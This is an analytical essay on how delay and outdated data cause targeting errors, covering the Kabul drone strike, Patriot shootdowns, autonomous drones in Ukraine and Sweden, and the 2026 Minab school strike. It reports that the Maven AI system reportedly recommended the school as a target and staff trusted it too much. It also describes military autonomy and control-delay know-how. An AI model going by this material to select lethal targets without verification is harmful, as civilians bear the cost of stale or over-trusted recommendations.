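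American forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla, and Ahmadi drove one. The Intercept (2021) reports that the errors arose during the eight hours they watched him from the air. In that time, a team in Qatar made a series of assumptions and took a computer bag as a sign of an attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

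Bayes' rule shows how hours of watching can make this worse. In an invented example, 100 cars in a city match a description and one belongs to an attacker, so each has a 1% chance of being the attacker's. Observers watch one of these cars and see its driver do ten ordinary things, such as visiting an office or loading the boot. If an attacker and an innocent driver are equally likely to do each of them, the chance stays at 1%. But if the observers treat each as twice as likely from an attacker, their estimate rises to 91%. A small bias can thus turn a long series of uninformative observations into near-certainty.

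The published conclusions do not mention late pictures. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that the video contained a warning in time, but the team missed it. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study data that the team had to digest in hours. That is a fair caution against hindsight, but the team still had eight hours, about 130 times as long as the captain of the Vincennes had. The extra time helped little because the team kept interpreting what it saw based on the same assumption.

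Said found no violation of the law and no individual negligence that amounted to a crime. He called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that such errors are hard to excuse as honest mistakes made in the moment, because a drone strike involves complex analysis, unlike a guard's split-second decision to fire at a speeding car. Said's remedies included checks against confirmation bias and better communication, which the article considers modest.

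Such a check could require someone to describe what an innocent man would have done that day, then look for movements that fit only one of the two explanations. This is a practical way to address the problem of the bakery beside the gate, because it adds the missing possibility to the list.

The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that US Central Command knew on the day of the strike about possible civilian casualties. Its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, publicly acknowledged the mistake 19 days later, at a briefing transcribed by U.S. Central Command (2021).

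## How fielded weapon systems have dealt with delay

The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to decide, and the observers in Kabul had hours. With many weapons, people have only seconds to decide, or have no working link to the weapon. Designers and commanders have responded to delay in four main ways, and most weapons combine more than one.

| Response | What it solves | What can newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|
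| Shorten the time from seeing to acting | The target has less time to move | Nobody has time to check what the target is |
| Move the sensor closer to the target | Observations are newer and more detailed | The view is narrow, and the link to the sensor may be slow or fail |
| Attack only what cannot move much | An old position is still correct | The place may have a new use |
| Let a machine act within limits set beforehand | The attack doesn't have to wait for an operator | The limits may not suit the situation, and nobody may be able to step in |

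### Guns that defend ships at close range

An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres from the ship. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it covers that distance in under 90 seconds. Warships first try to stop it with missiles of their own. If those fail, many can fire an automatic gun with a range of only a kilometre or two. The best known is the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980.

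The missile crosses the last 1.5 kilometres in 5 seconds. Pilots take an average of 3.3 seconds to respond to a controller's routine instruction, and a crew member who took that long would leave the gun 1.7 seconds to fire. The crew therefore decide beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself. If it may, its radar and computer aim and fire it.

The short range also makes prediction much easier. A shell is in the air for about 2 seconds, while the gunners Wiener hoped to help had to allow for 20. In a tenth of the time, the same acceleration takes a target only a hundredth as far from its predicted position. The radar tracks the gun's own shells and corrects the aim by the amount they miss, so the first prediction matters less.

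The Phalanx gun has seldom had to fire at a real missile. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx in the Red Sea against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile, according to American officials. The gun's failures are better documented. When two Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, the crew had not switched the gun to automatic. On 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of decoy material as an Iraqi missile approached. The frigate USS Jarrett had its gun on automatic, and the gun fired at the cloud, hitting the Missouri with four rounds. During an exercise in 1996, the gun of the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both airmen ejected safely.

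A crew that leaves the gun off may react too late, but leaving it on means trusting the gun to select the right target. Commanders can tolerate this more easily at sea than elsewhere, because few friendly objects fly towards a warship at high speed within two kilometres of it. That was not the case in the 1996 exercise.

### Remotely piloted aircraft

A drone carries a camera close to the target while its crew stays far away. The crew gets a detailed and almost continuous view, but both the images and the commands take time to arrive.

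A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 35,800 kilometres, so a signal sent up to it and back down travels at least 71,600 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. Hayashi and colleagues cite 0.72 seconds as the achievable one-way delay, so about two thirds of it must come from processing and relaying the signal. Faster equipment can reduce that part, but reducing the travel time requires a lower satellite or a different route.

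Such a delay matters little at cruising height, where an autopilot keeps the aircraft steady and a small error does no harm. It matters a great deal over a runway. Suppose a pilot sees that the aircraft is off the centre line and moves it back at a speed proportional to the offset on the screen. If x is the offset, k is how briskly the pilot corrects, and D is the total delay from a change in position to the correction, then:

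rate of change of x at time t = −k × x(t − D)

If kD is below about 0.37, the aircraft returns to the line without overshooting. Above that, it swings from side to side, and above about 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. Pilots call this pilot-induced oscillation.

A pilot beside the runway, with a direct radio link and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, can correct at a rate k of up to 1.2 per second without overshooting. Over a satellite link, the total delay D is 0.72 seconds each way plus the same reaction time, or 1.74 seconds, and the highest rate that avoids overshooting falls to 0.21 per second. If the remote pilot corrected at 1.2 per second, kD would be 2.1, and the swings would grow until the aircraft left the runway. The remote pilot could correct more slowly, but would then not have time to recover from a gust just before touchdown.

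Control delay is most dangerous during take-off and landing, so the US Air Force long stationed separate drone crews near the runway to handle both. These crews handed the aircraft over to a distant crew once it was in the air. This arrangement shortens the delay when it matters most, but it requires people and equipment near the war zone and a handover on every flight. The US Army instead gave its large drones automatic landing, which the Air Force later adopted. A distant crew can then order a landing by satellite, and the aircraft makes the quick corrections itself.

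Moving the sensor closer does not help the people watching to understand what they see, as the Kabul strike showed.

### Targets that stay where they are

The US Navy avoided the problem of moving ships by using its Tomahawks mainly against targets on land. Buildings don't move, so a picture taken weeks ago still gives the right position. This approach rules out targets that can drive away, unless someone can watch them until the weapon arrives.

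Targeting data can give a building's correct location but be out of date about its use. On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guards naval compound until a wall separated the two, some time between 2013 and 2016. Former military officials blamed stale data for the strike. The coordinates were correct, but the data were about ten years out of date if they still showed the old boundary.

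### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, which had failed at Dhahran because of a clock error, did well against missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three men on board.

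The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, describes how a battery mistook this large, two-person aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery crew's screen showed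 a missile coming straight at them, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Waiting makes the observer's picture worse in most of the cases so far, but here it would have supplied the missing evidence. The crew could not know that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

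They also couldn't easily ask anyone, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

The crew's training, like the screen, encouraged them to fire. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and practised against generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. The Register (2004) quotes a description of the soldiers as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The inquiry's summary supports the point about reliance on technology but calls the crew fully trained. Soldiers with more of the same training might well have done the same.

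On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot classified one of the two lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other, which must have been White's, as a ballistic missile. It adds that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one, so people made mistakes as well as automatic systems.

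These errors were much more likely to matter because real targets were rare. During the 30 days the board examined, Patriot engaged nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but 18% of the eleven known targets it engaged. Some sorties never came near a battery, while others passed several, and the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. When friendly aircraft outnumber real targets by this much, a classifier needs an extremely low error rate before a crew can safely act on its output alone.

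The board attributed part of the problem to Patriot's largely automatic operation, which a heavy missile attack would require but which was poorly suited to Iraq, where there were many friendly aircraft and very few missiles. It recommended more operator control, better identification equipment, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A report by the think tank CNAS (2017) likewise describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

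Giving operators more control uses up some of the time that automation saves. That was acceptable in 2003, when there were nine missiles in a month. A crew facing dozens at once could not check each one, so the right amount of automation depends on the battle, and someone has to notice when the battle changes. The safe corridors avoid this trade-off because they reduce the number of ambiguous tracks without slowing anyone down.

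### Terminal autonomy in Ukraine and Russia

*Terminal autonomy* is a weapon's ability to complete the last part of an attack without a link to its operator. It spread in the war between Russia and Ukraine mainly because both armies jam each other's radio signals, and a drone that depends on its pilot is useless once the pilot loses the video feed.

Links also fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, told Business Insider that one attack drone communicates by satellite but may lose the signal in a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive (reported by the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). The dive comes at the end of an attack, when losing the link does the most harm. If the signal fails 5 seconds before impact, a drone that keeps to its last instruction will probably miss a driver who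 brakes hard, while one that can still detect the vehicle can follow it.

Zhluktenko describes drones whose operator finds an object and marks it as the target. The software then follows that object and corrects the drone's course until impact, even if the link fails. He stresses that these weapons are not fully autonomous, because a person still chooses what to attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also finds that autonomy is partial and that human oversight is still critical in decisions to engage.

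Public evidence about Russia is older and comes mostly from developers. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a Russian company announced in May 2025 that it had begun mass production of a light attack drone that can strike by itself after an operator has determined the target. As announced, the drone divides the work between person and machine much as the Ukrainian systems do, but the announcement doesn't show how Russian units use it.

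Jamming is no longer the only reason to give drones autonomous functions. A representative of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics told the same interviewers that these functions let one operator control more drones at once, which helps an army with fewer soldiers than its opponent. That advantage would remain even if radio links worked perfectly. But an operator who supervises ten drones has less time to look at each target, so they may choose less carefully even though the rule still requires a human to choose.

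The published figures on performance measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | Hits by autonomous attack drones from ventures of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google | DroneXL, retelling a New York Times investigation |
| Up to 95% | Share of the work of intercepting a drone that is automatic | Ukraine's defence ministry |
| Less than half | Targets that automatic targeting can capture | A Ukrainian drone developer |

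The trade site DroneXL (2026) draws on the work of C. J. Chivers, a reporter who spent 18 months at the front and in drone workshops. Its hit rate is therefore more credible than a figure in a sales brochure, but it is not an independent count. Checking it would require knowing how many drones took off, how many reached a target and how many the crews left out because the target was unsuitable.

The ministry's 95% means that the operator designates the target and the system carries out almost all the remaining steps. It doesn't measure how often the system hits the target.

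The lowest figure deserves some weight because its source, Matviyuk, makes semi-autonomous weapons and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". His figure is compatible with a hit rate of 70% among the targets the software can lock on to. If it can lock on to 40 targets in 100 and hits 70% of those, it hits 28. A maker could then truthfully advertise a 70% hit rate while soldiers saw only 28% of all targets hit.

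Independent observers have documented individual attacks. The AI Incident Database reproduces the New York Times' description of a 2025 strike on a warehouse in Borysivka. The drone lost its signal on the way down, kept adjusting its heading and speed, and exploded against an outside wall, while a second drone filmed it. Human-piloted drones had missed the same building. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any Russian soldiers. Such reports are good evidence that a drone can keep steering toward its target after losing its signal, but they provide almost no evidence of how often this works.

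A warehouse also cannot dodge, and neither could the parked aircraft among the targets in the most famous case, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases with drones launched from hidden trucks. According to 24 Канал, the drones lost their signal, continued along programmed routes and hit their designated targets automatically. In both cases the machine overcame a broken link, but the attacks provide little evidence about the harder problem of hitting a target that evades.

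Even with autonomy, Ukraine still depended on its communication links in the autumn of 2026. That October, Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported that interruptions to Starlink, the satellite internet service, threatened progress in intercepting drones. An interceptor may be able to finish an attack alone, but someone still has to find the incoming drone and send the interceptor towards it.

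### The Swedish trial of January 2026

In a January 2026 trial in Sweden, a small drone chose its own target, a decision that Ukrainian operators keep for themselves. It detected several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and attacked it with explosives. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that nobody intervened between the start of the mission and the strike. BAE Systems Bofors made the drone, and Scaleout Systems, a Swedish start-up with NATO backing, supplied the AI.

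People still defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button that started it. According to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), the drone also relied on a map drawn by a human. The people in Sweden approved an area and a way of ranking whatever the drone might find there, whereas a Ukrainian operator approves one particular object.

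The trial showed that the drone could choose and strike a target without help. But a pilot stood by to take over and the link stayed up throughout, so the trial did not test what would happen under jamming or after a mistake that nobody could correct. Bofors's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike, so the public account depends largely on Scaleout and journalists.

The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, could find its own targets before the Swedish drone did. It can attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch by detecting their transmissions, and few civilian objects send out a similar signal. The Swedish drone, however, had to recognise a vehicle by its appearance.

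That recognition comes with a probability. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen showed a military vehicle's type and a figure of 89%. If such figures are accurate, about one in nine identifications at that level is wrong. The figures may be less accurate in a new place, much as a Kalman filter's stated error is too small when the target stops behaving as the model assumes.

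The number of other objects in the area matters as much as the model. Suppose a model recognises 90% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for armoured ones. On a range with one armoured vehicle and one truck, its "armoured" label is correct about 95% of the time. In a district with one armoured vehicle and 20 others, the same model's label is correct only 47% of the time. The Patriot had this problem in 2003. Drawing a smaller area on the map is one of the few remedies available before launch.

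Scaleout says it can retrain a model from the desert to work in a city within a day, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026). That would help if conditions change slowly and someone checks the new labels, but the model could still be a day behind an adversary who repaints a vehicle overnight.

### Losing the chance to call off an attack

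A camera on board the weapon removes the communication delay between seeing the target and steering towards it, but it does not make recognition more reliable. The Patriot crew had an accurate position for the Tornado, and the Jarrett's gun hit close enough to what it was aiming at. But both had chosen the wrong object, so newer position data would only have made the attacks more accurate.

While the link works, a person may still notice such a mistake. If the signal takes one second each way and the operator needs another second to react, the operator can call off an attack because of something that happens 3 seconds before impact. If the link fails 20 seconds before impact, the operator can't call off the attack because of anything that happens after that, even if they learn of it from another source. In 20 seconds, a person walking at an ordinary pace covers 28 metres, enough to come out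 of a house and reach a parked vehicle.

The machine then has to predict the target's position only a fraction of a second ahead, but the operator has to decide whether to attack at least 20 seconds ahead. The operator has to judge whether the target will still be lawful and who will be near it, and the machine will attack even if that judgement turns out to be wrong.

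## Identification, law and human control when the picture is old

An attacker needs to know more than where a target is. An attack is lawful only if the target is military, and the harm it does depends on who is nearby at impact. The target's status and the people nearby can both change even if the coordinates remain correct.

| What the attacker believes | How fast it can become false | What would reveal the change |
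|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is at this point | Seconds | A new detection |
| Nobody else is close to it | Seconds to minutes | A wider view of the surroundings |
| The soldier is still fighting | Seconds, if he surrenders or is wounded | Close observation |
| The building is empty | Hours, with the working day | Looks at different times of day |
| The building has a military use | Months or years | Old pictures beside new ones, or local records |

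Buildings change use slowly, but errors still build up over a long list. Suppose that one military building in a hundred passes into civilian use each year. A ten-year-old label is then still right with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so a list of 1,000 such labels contains about 96 wrong ones. A Kalman filter's stated uncertainty grows when no reports arrive, but a database entry normally has no uncertainty figure, so a label from 2013 looks as certain as one from last week.

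### The school at Minab

A Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during morning lessons on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. UN investigators later put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, down from 168 in earlier reports. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

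Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the visible signs that the school had separated from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base by 2016. The site lost its watchtowers and gained a fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school had a website or other online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to American commands, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly produced coordinates from that label without checking it against current images.

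The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but Bloomberg described the findings in September 2026, citing officials familiar with them. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises that account as a chain of failures involving old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some analysts had noticed the walls, entrances and playground, but the change never reached the main targeting database.

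The software is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

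The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* retells a Los Angeles Times report that colleagues missed an analyst's note about the site and that the military's systems did not exchange data. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old records, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". One source said a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes at the site. These accounts agree well, but their sources are mostly anonymous and may overlap, so they can't be treated as fully independent.

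The problem may go well beyond one record. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that some records went years without review and senior staff accepted this. If those rules covered the Minab record, it should have been reviewed about twice between the appearance of the wall and the strike, even at five-year intervals. Even with perfect compliance, reviews five years apart could leave a new school with a military label for up to five years, and for two and a half on average.

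### Faster processing of an old record

Maven reportedly cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Saving five hours would shorten a ten-year delay by about one part in 17,500.

The speed may also have made a check less likely. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked in the first 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) gives nearly 2,000 in four days, or about one every three minutes. Neither rate shows how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many people worked at once and prepared some targets before the war. But Woodcock and Dorsey argue that what planners call friction is often the time when somebody doubts a target and checks it.

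Haste is a poor excuse for this strike. Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, points out that the long military build-up before the first day gave planners the opportunity to choose that day's targets with great care (Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*).

The software's share of the blame is still disputed. Officials told reporters that an AI error was unlikely, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the mistake to people. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. These statements are consistent with Bloomberg's account. People kept the wrong label and approved the attack, but in between, software may have put the site on a list and made the evidence for it look stronger than it was. Just Security suggests that such a system can give an old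 error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

Semafor adds that reviewers with only the outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison. CNN's sources weaken that defence, because a warning that a record is old is a reason to doubt it.

It is also unclear whether the site would have been on the list without Maven. Reports differ on which language models the system used. The Decoder mentions Anthropic's Claude, with roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day, while Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of the 5,000. Neither figure shows which model, if any, handled the Minab record.

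### What the UN inquiry found

In a report published on 17 September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had gone after the first. Just Security had earlier reported three missiles and said the children were sheltering in a prayer room.

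The missiles hit the intended building, but this does not show that planners knew it was a school. The mission's case concerns what the planners failed to check. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that the failure went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States acted with recklessness.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. A Just Security analysis, written while the American inquiry was still preliminary, argues that the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and that a military charge of dereliction of duty is more realistic. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that a reckless attack may still be criminal. The ignored warnings that CNN later reported strengthen the case for recklessness. They don't establish knowledge, because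 someone warned that a record is old may still not know that the building is a school.

The mission worked from satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and interviews. Such evidence can show what the missiles hit much better than it can show what American planners knew. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

### What Central Command changed

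After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing targets before commanders authorise a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so someone has to act on the problems it flags.

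Flags are useful only if people take them seriously, and CNN's sources say that officials had already ignored some. More flags could make this worse. Suppose 5 buildings on a list of 1,000 have changed their use, and the software flags 90% of the changed buildings and 10% of the others. It then raises about 104 flags, of which four or five are right. Reviewers who find that 19 out of 20 flags are false will be tempted to skip the rest. A rule that keeps a target off the list until someone has compared it with a recent picture would be slower, but it would not depend on reviewers' patience with false flags.

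### What Article 57 requires

The main legal rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but Boothby considers them bound by these rules, and Just Security describes the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. The duties most relevant to an old picture are:

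- to take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation
- to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is not civilian
- to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time and equipment available, so the article sets no maximum age for a picture. In practice, how old a picture can be depends on whether the important facts could have changed since the last observation and whether the attacker could have looked again.

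At Minab, the building's label was about ten years out of date, the building could not move, and ordinary satellite pictures showed the change. Just Security finds this hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute and a poor radio connection, so they could do far less. It is harder to excuse their commanders, who had weeks to arrange better communications.

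A picture a few hours old is usually good evidence of a building's purpose but poor evidence of who is inside. An attacker who saw an empty office at midnight cannot assume it will be empty at ten in the morning. An hour-old sighting of a vehicle in a town is almost useless for judging who is beside it now. The attacker may have to look again, wait, or use a weapon with a smaller effect.

The duty to cancel matters more when the last look is only seconds old, and it depends on a working link to the weapon. The Navy's 2015 test showed that a Tomahawk can receive new target information in flight. Boothby wants the Minab inquiry to establish whether an operator controlled the weapon through a camera, and whether the pictures would have led an attentive operator to divert it. Just Security raises a similar question about the later missiles. If nobody reassessed the target after the first explosion,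 the attackers may have failed to take constant care, even if they had honestly mistaken the building for part of the base.

The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to weapons that lose their link, because it applies when something "becomes apparent", and an attacker who can no longer see the target learns very little. Taken alone, the clause would favour attackers who avoid looking. One answer is that people who give up the chance to cancel must be more certain beforehand, and their certainty must cover the whole period until impact.

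Artillery is lawful even though gunners cannot recall a shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two on a point that its crew chose. A drone that its crew cannot recall may search an area for hours, which leaves much more time for the situation to change, and the crew may not know in advance what it will attack.

Boothby stresses that investigators must judge planners by the information available to them at the time, but he also holds attackers responsible for gathering as much information as they reasonably can. This protects planners who checked carefully and were still wrong, but not those who could easily have obtained better information. Just Security notes that the United States accepts a reasonable belief, held in good faith, that a target is lawful. Under that standard, the question is whether it was reasonable to believe a ten-year-old label.

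Commanders must also set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, according to a review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal, which Völkerrechtsblog cites. During that campaign American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners used an outdated map, so the problem of old information predates Maven. Völkerrechtsblog argues that where software now filters the evidence, verifying a target also means checking that the software is reliable. No officer can do this during an air campaign, so the software has to be checked before the war.

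The defender has duties too. Boothby thinks Iran clearly breached its obligation to protect its own civilians when it put a school so close to a base. Under the same treaty, one side's breach does not release the other from its duties to civilians.

### The argument for letting the machine decide

Delay provides one of the more persuasive arguments for autonomous weapons:

1. The link to a human is too slow, or fails when it is most needed.
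2. The weapon's own sensors show the target as it is now.
3. Whoever has the newest picture is best placed to decide.
4. The weapon should therefore decide.

The claim about slow links is strongest for a ship's gun, which has about five seconds to stop a missile, and much weaker for most attacks on land. The observers in Kabul had eight hours, and the planners of the Minab strike had years to notice the school. A satellite link adds a second or two, which rarely affects the choice of a building. Supporters of autonomy can reply that jamming cuts the link, as it often does in Ukraine. But a lost link could also be a reason to stop the attack. If weapons always stopped when they lost the link, an enemy could defeat every attack by jamming. Terminal autonomy avoids much of this problem without letting the weapon choose its target, because a person has already picked it.

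A weapon's sensors show the present, but only what is in front of them. They may show a van in a yard but not the family that went into the house an hour earlier. The weapon also compares its new pictures with older information, such as a model from before the war, a map from before the launch and a list of protected sites that may be older still. Designers can load more of this information on board and update it before each flight. This helps only if the lists are right, and the list used at Minab was wrong.

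A skilled person's older identification can be more reliable than a machine's newer one. Suppose that a trained person with a good view misidentifies 2% of vehicles and a machine misidentifies 10%. Suppose also that with each minute after the person's last look, the chance that something has changed enough to make the attack wrong rises by one percentage point. The person's decision is then better for the first eight minutes, after which the machine's is. These rates are invented, and real ones would vary with the place, the target and the enemy's efforts to deceive. The same trade-off exists between a precise sensor that reports late and a rough one that reports promptly.

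Combining a person's identification with a check by the weapon on arrival is often better than relying on either alone. One minute after the person's last look, about 3% of attacks would be wrong. If the weapon's check calls off two thirds of those, the figure falls to about 1%, though the check will also call off some proper attacks. A weapon that is allowed to select a different target, rather than only call off the attack, adds its own mistakes to the person's.

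The best version of the claim that fresher sensing can spare civilians supports letting a weapon stop an attack but not choose one. An enemy could exploit such a weapon by painting a playground on a depot, but the attacker would lose a shot and have to look again, which is a much smaller harm than hitting a school. At Minab, a camera might have recognised the painted sports field in the last few seconds, but planners could have seen the same field in satellite pictures years earlier.

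Evidence from real wars does not yet support the claim that AI reduces civilian harm overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced early military AI in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the rise alone does not show that the software caused it. The investigation also studied software that helped people choose targets, so it provides little evidence about a weapon that checks its target on arrival.

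Even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than people, the question of who is responsible for its mistakes would remain. Just Security argues that legal responsibility for verification cannot be delegated to an algorithm. Supporters of autonomy can accept this and say that the commander who launches the weapon remains responsible, as with a homing missile. That argument holds if the commander can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. A commander who releases it over a whole province for a day cannot, which is why proposals for regulation concentrate on limits on use.

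### Limits on time, area and target

Limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may act reduce the number of things that can go wrong after the last human decision. As a rough guide:

expected mistaken identifications = r × A × T × e

Here r is the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour, A is the area, T is the time the weapon spends searching, and e is the share of those vehicles that it mistakes for military ones. If r is 0.1 and e is 5%, searching 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes produces about 0.0008 mistakes on average, or fewer than one per thousand missions. Searching 100 square kilometres for 10 hours produces 5, although a drone that destroys itself in the attack can act on only one. Because the factors multiply, halving both the area and the time cuts the expected number of mistakes to a quarter. The formula gives a lower bound because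 it ignores vehicles that were already in the area when the search began.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed such limits in May 2021. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023.

| | Red Cross proposal, 2021 | US directive, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration and area | Legal limits on both, and on the scale of use | Limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions |
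| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature | No type of object excluded |
| Weapons that select people | Banned | Allowed, subject to senior review |
| Places with civilians | No use where civilians are present | Use allowed within the laws of war |
| Human role | Supervision, with the ability to step in and switch off in time | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
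| Legal force | Would bind states that joined a treaty | An internal policy |

The two texts overlap in part. The directive required that a weapon unable to stay within its intended time and area should end the engagement or ask its operator for further instructions. But it let the department decide the size of the area, whereas the Red Cross wants outside rules. The American approach allows for differences between a gun at sea and a drone over a city, which a single limit would handle badly. Its weakness is that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and commanders under pressure may come to accept less and less judgement as appropriate.

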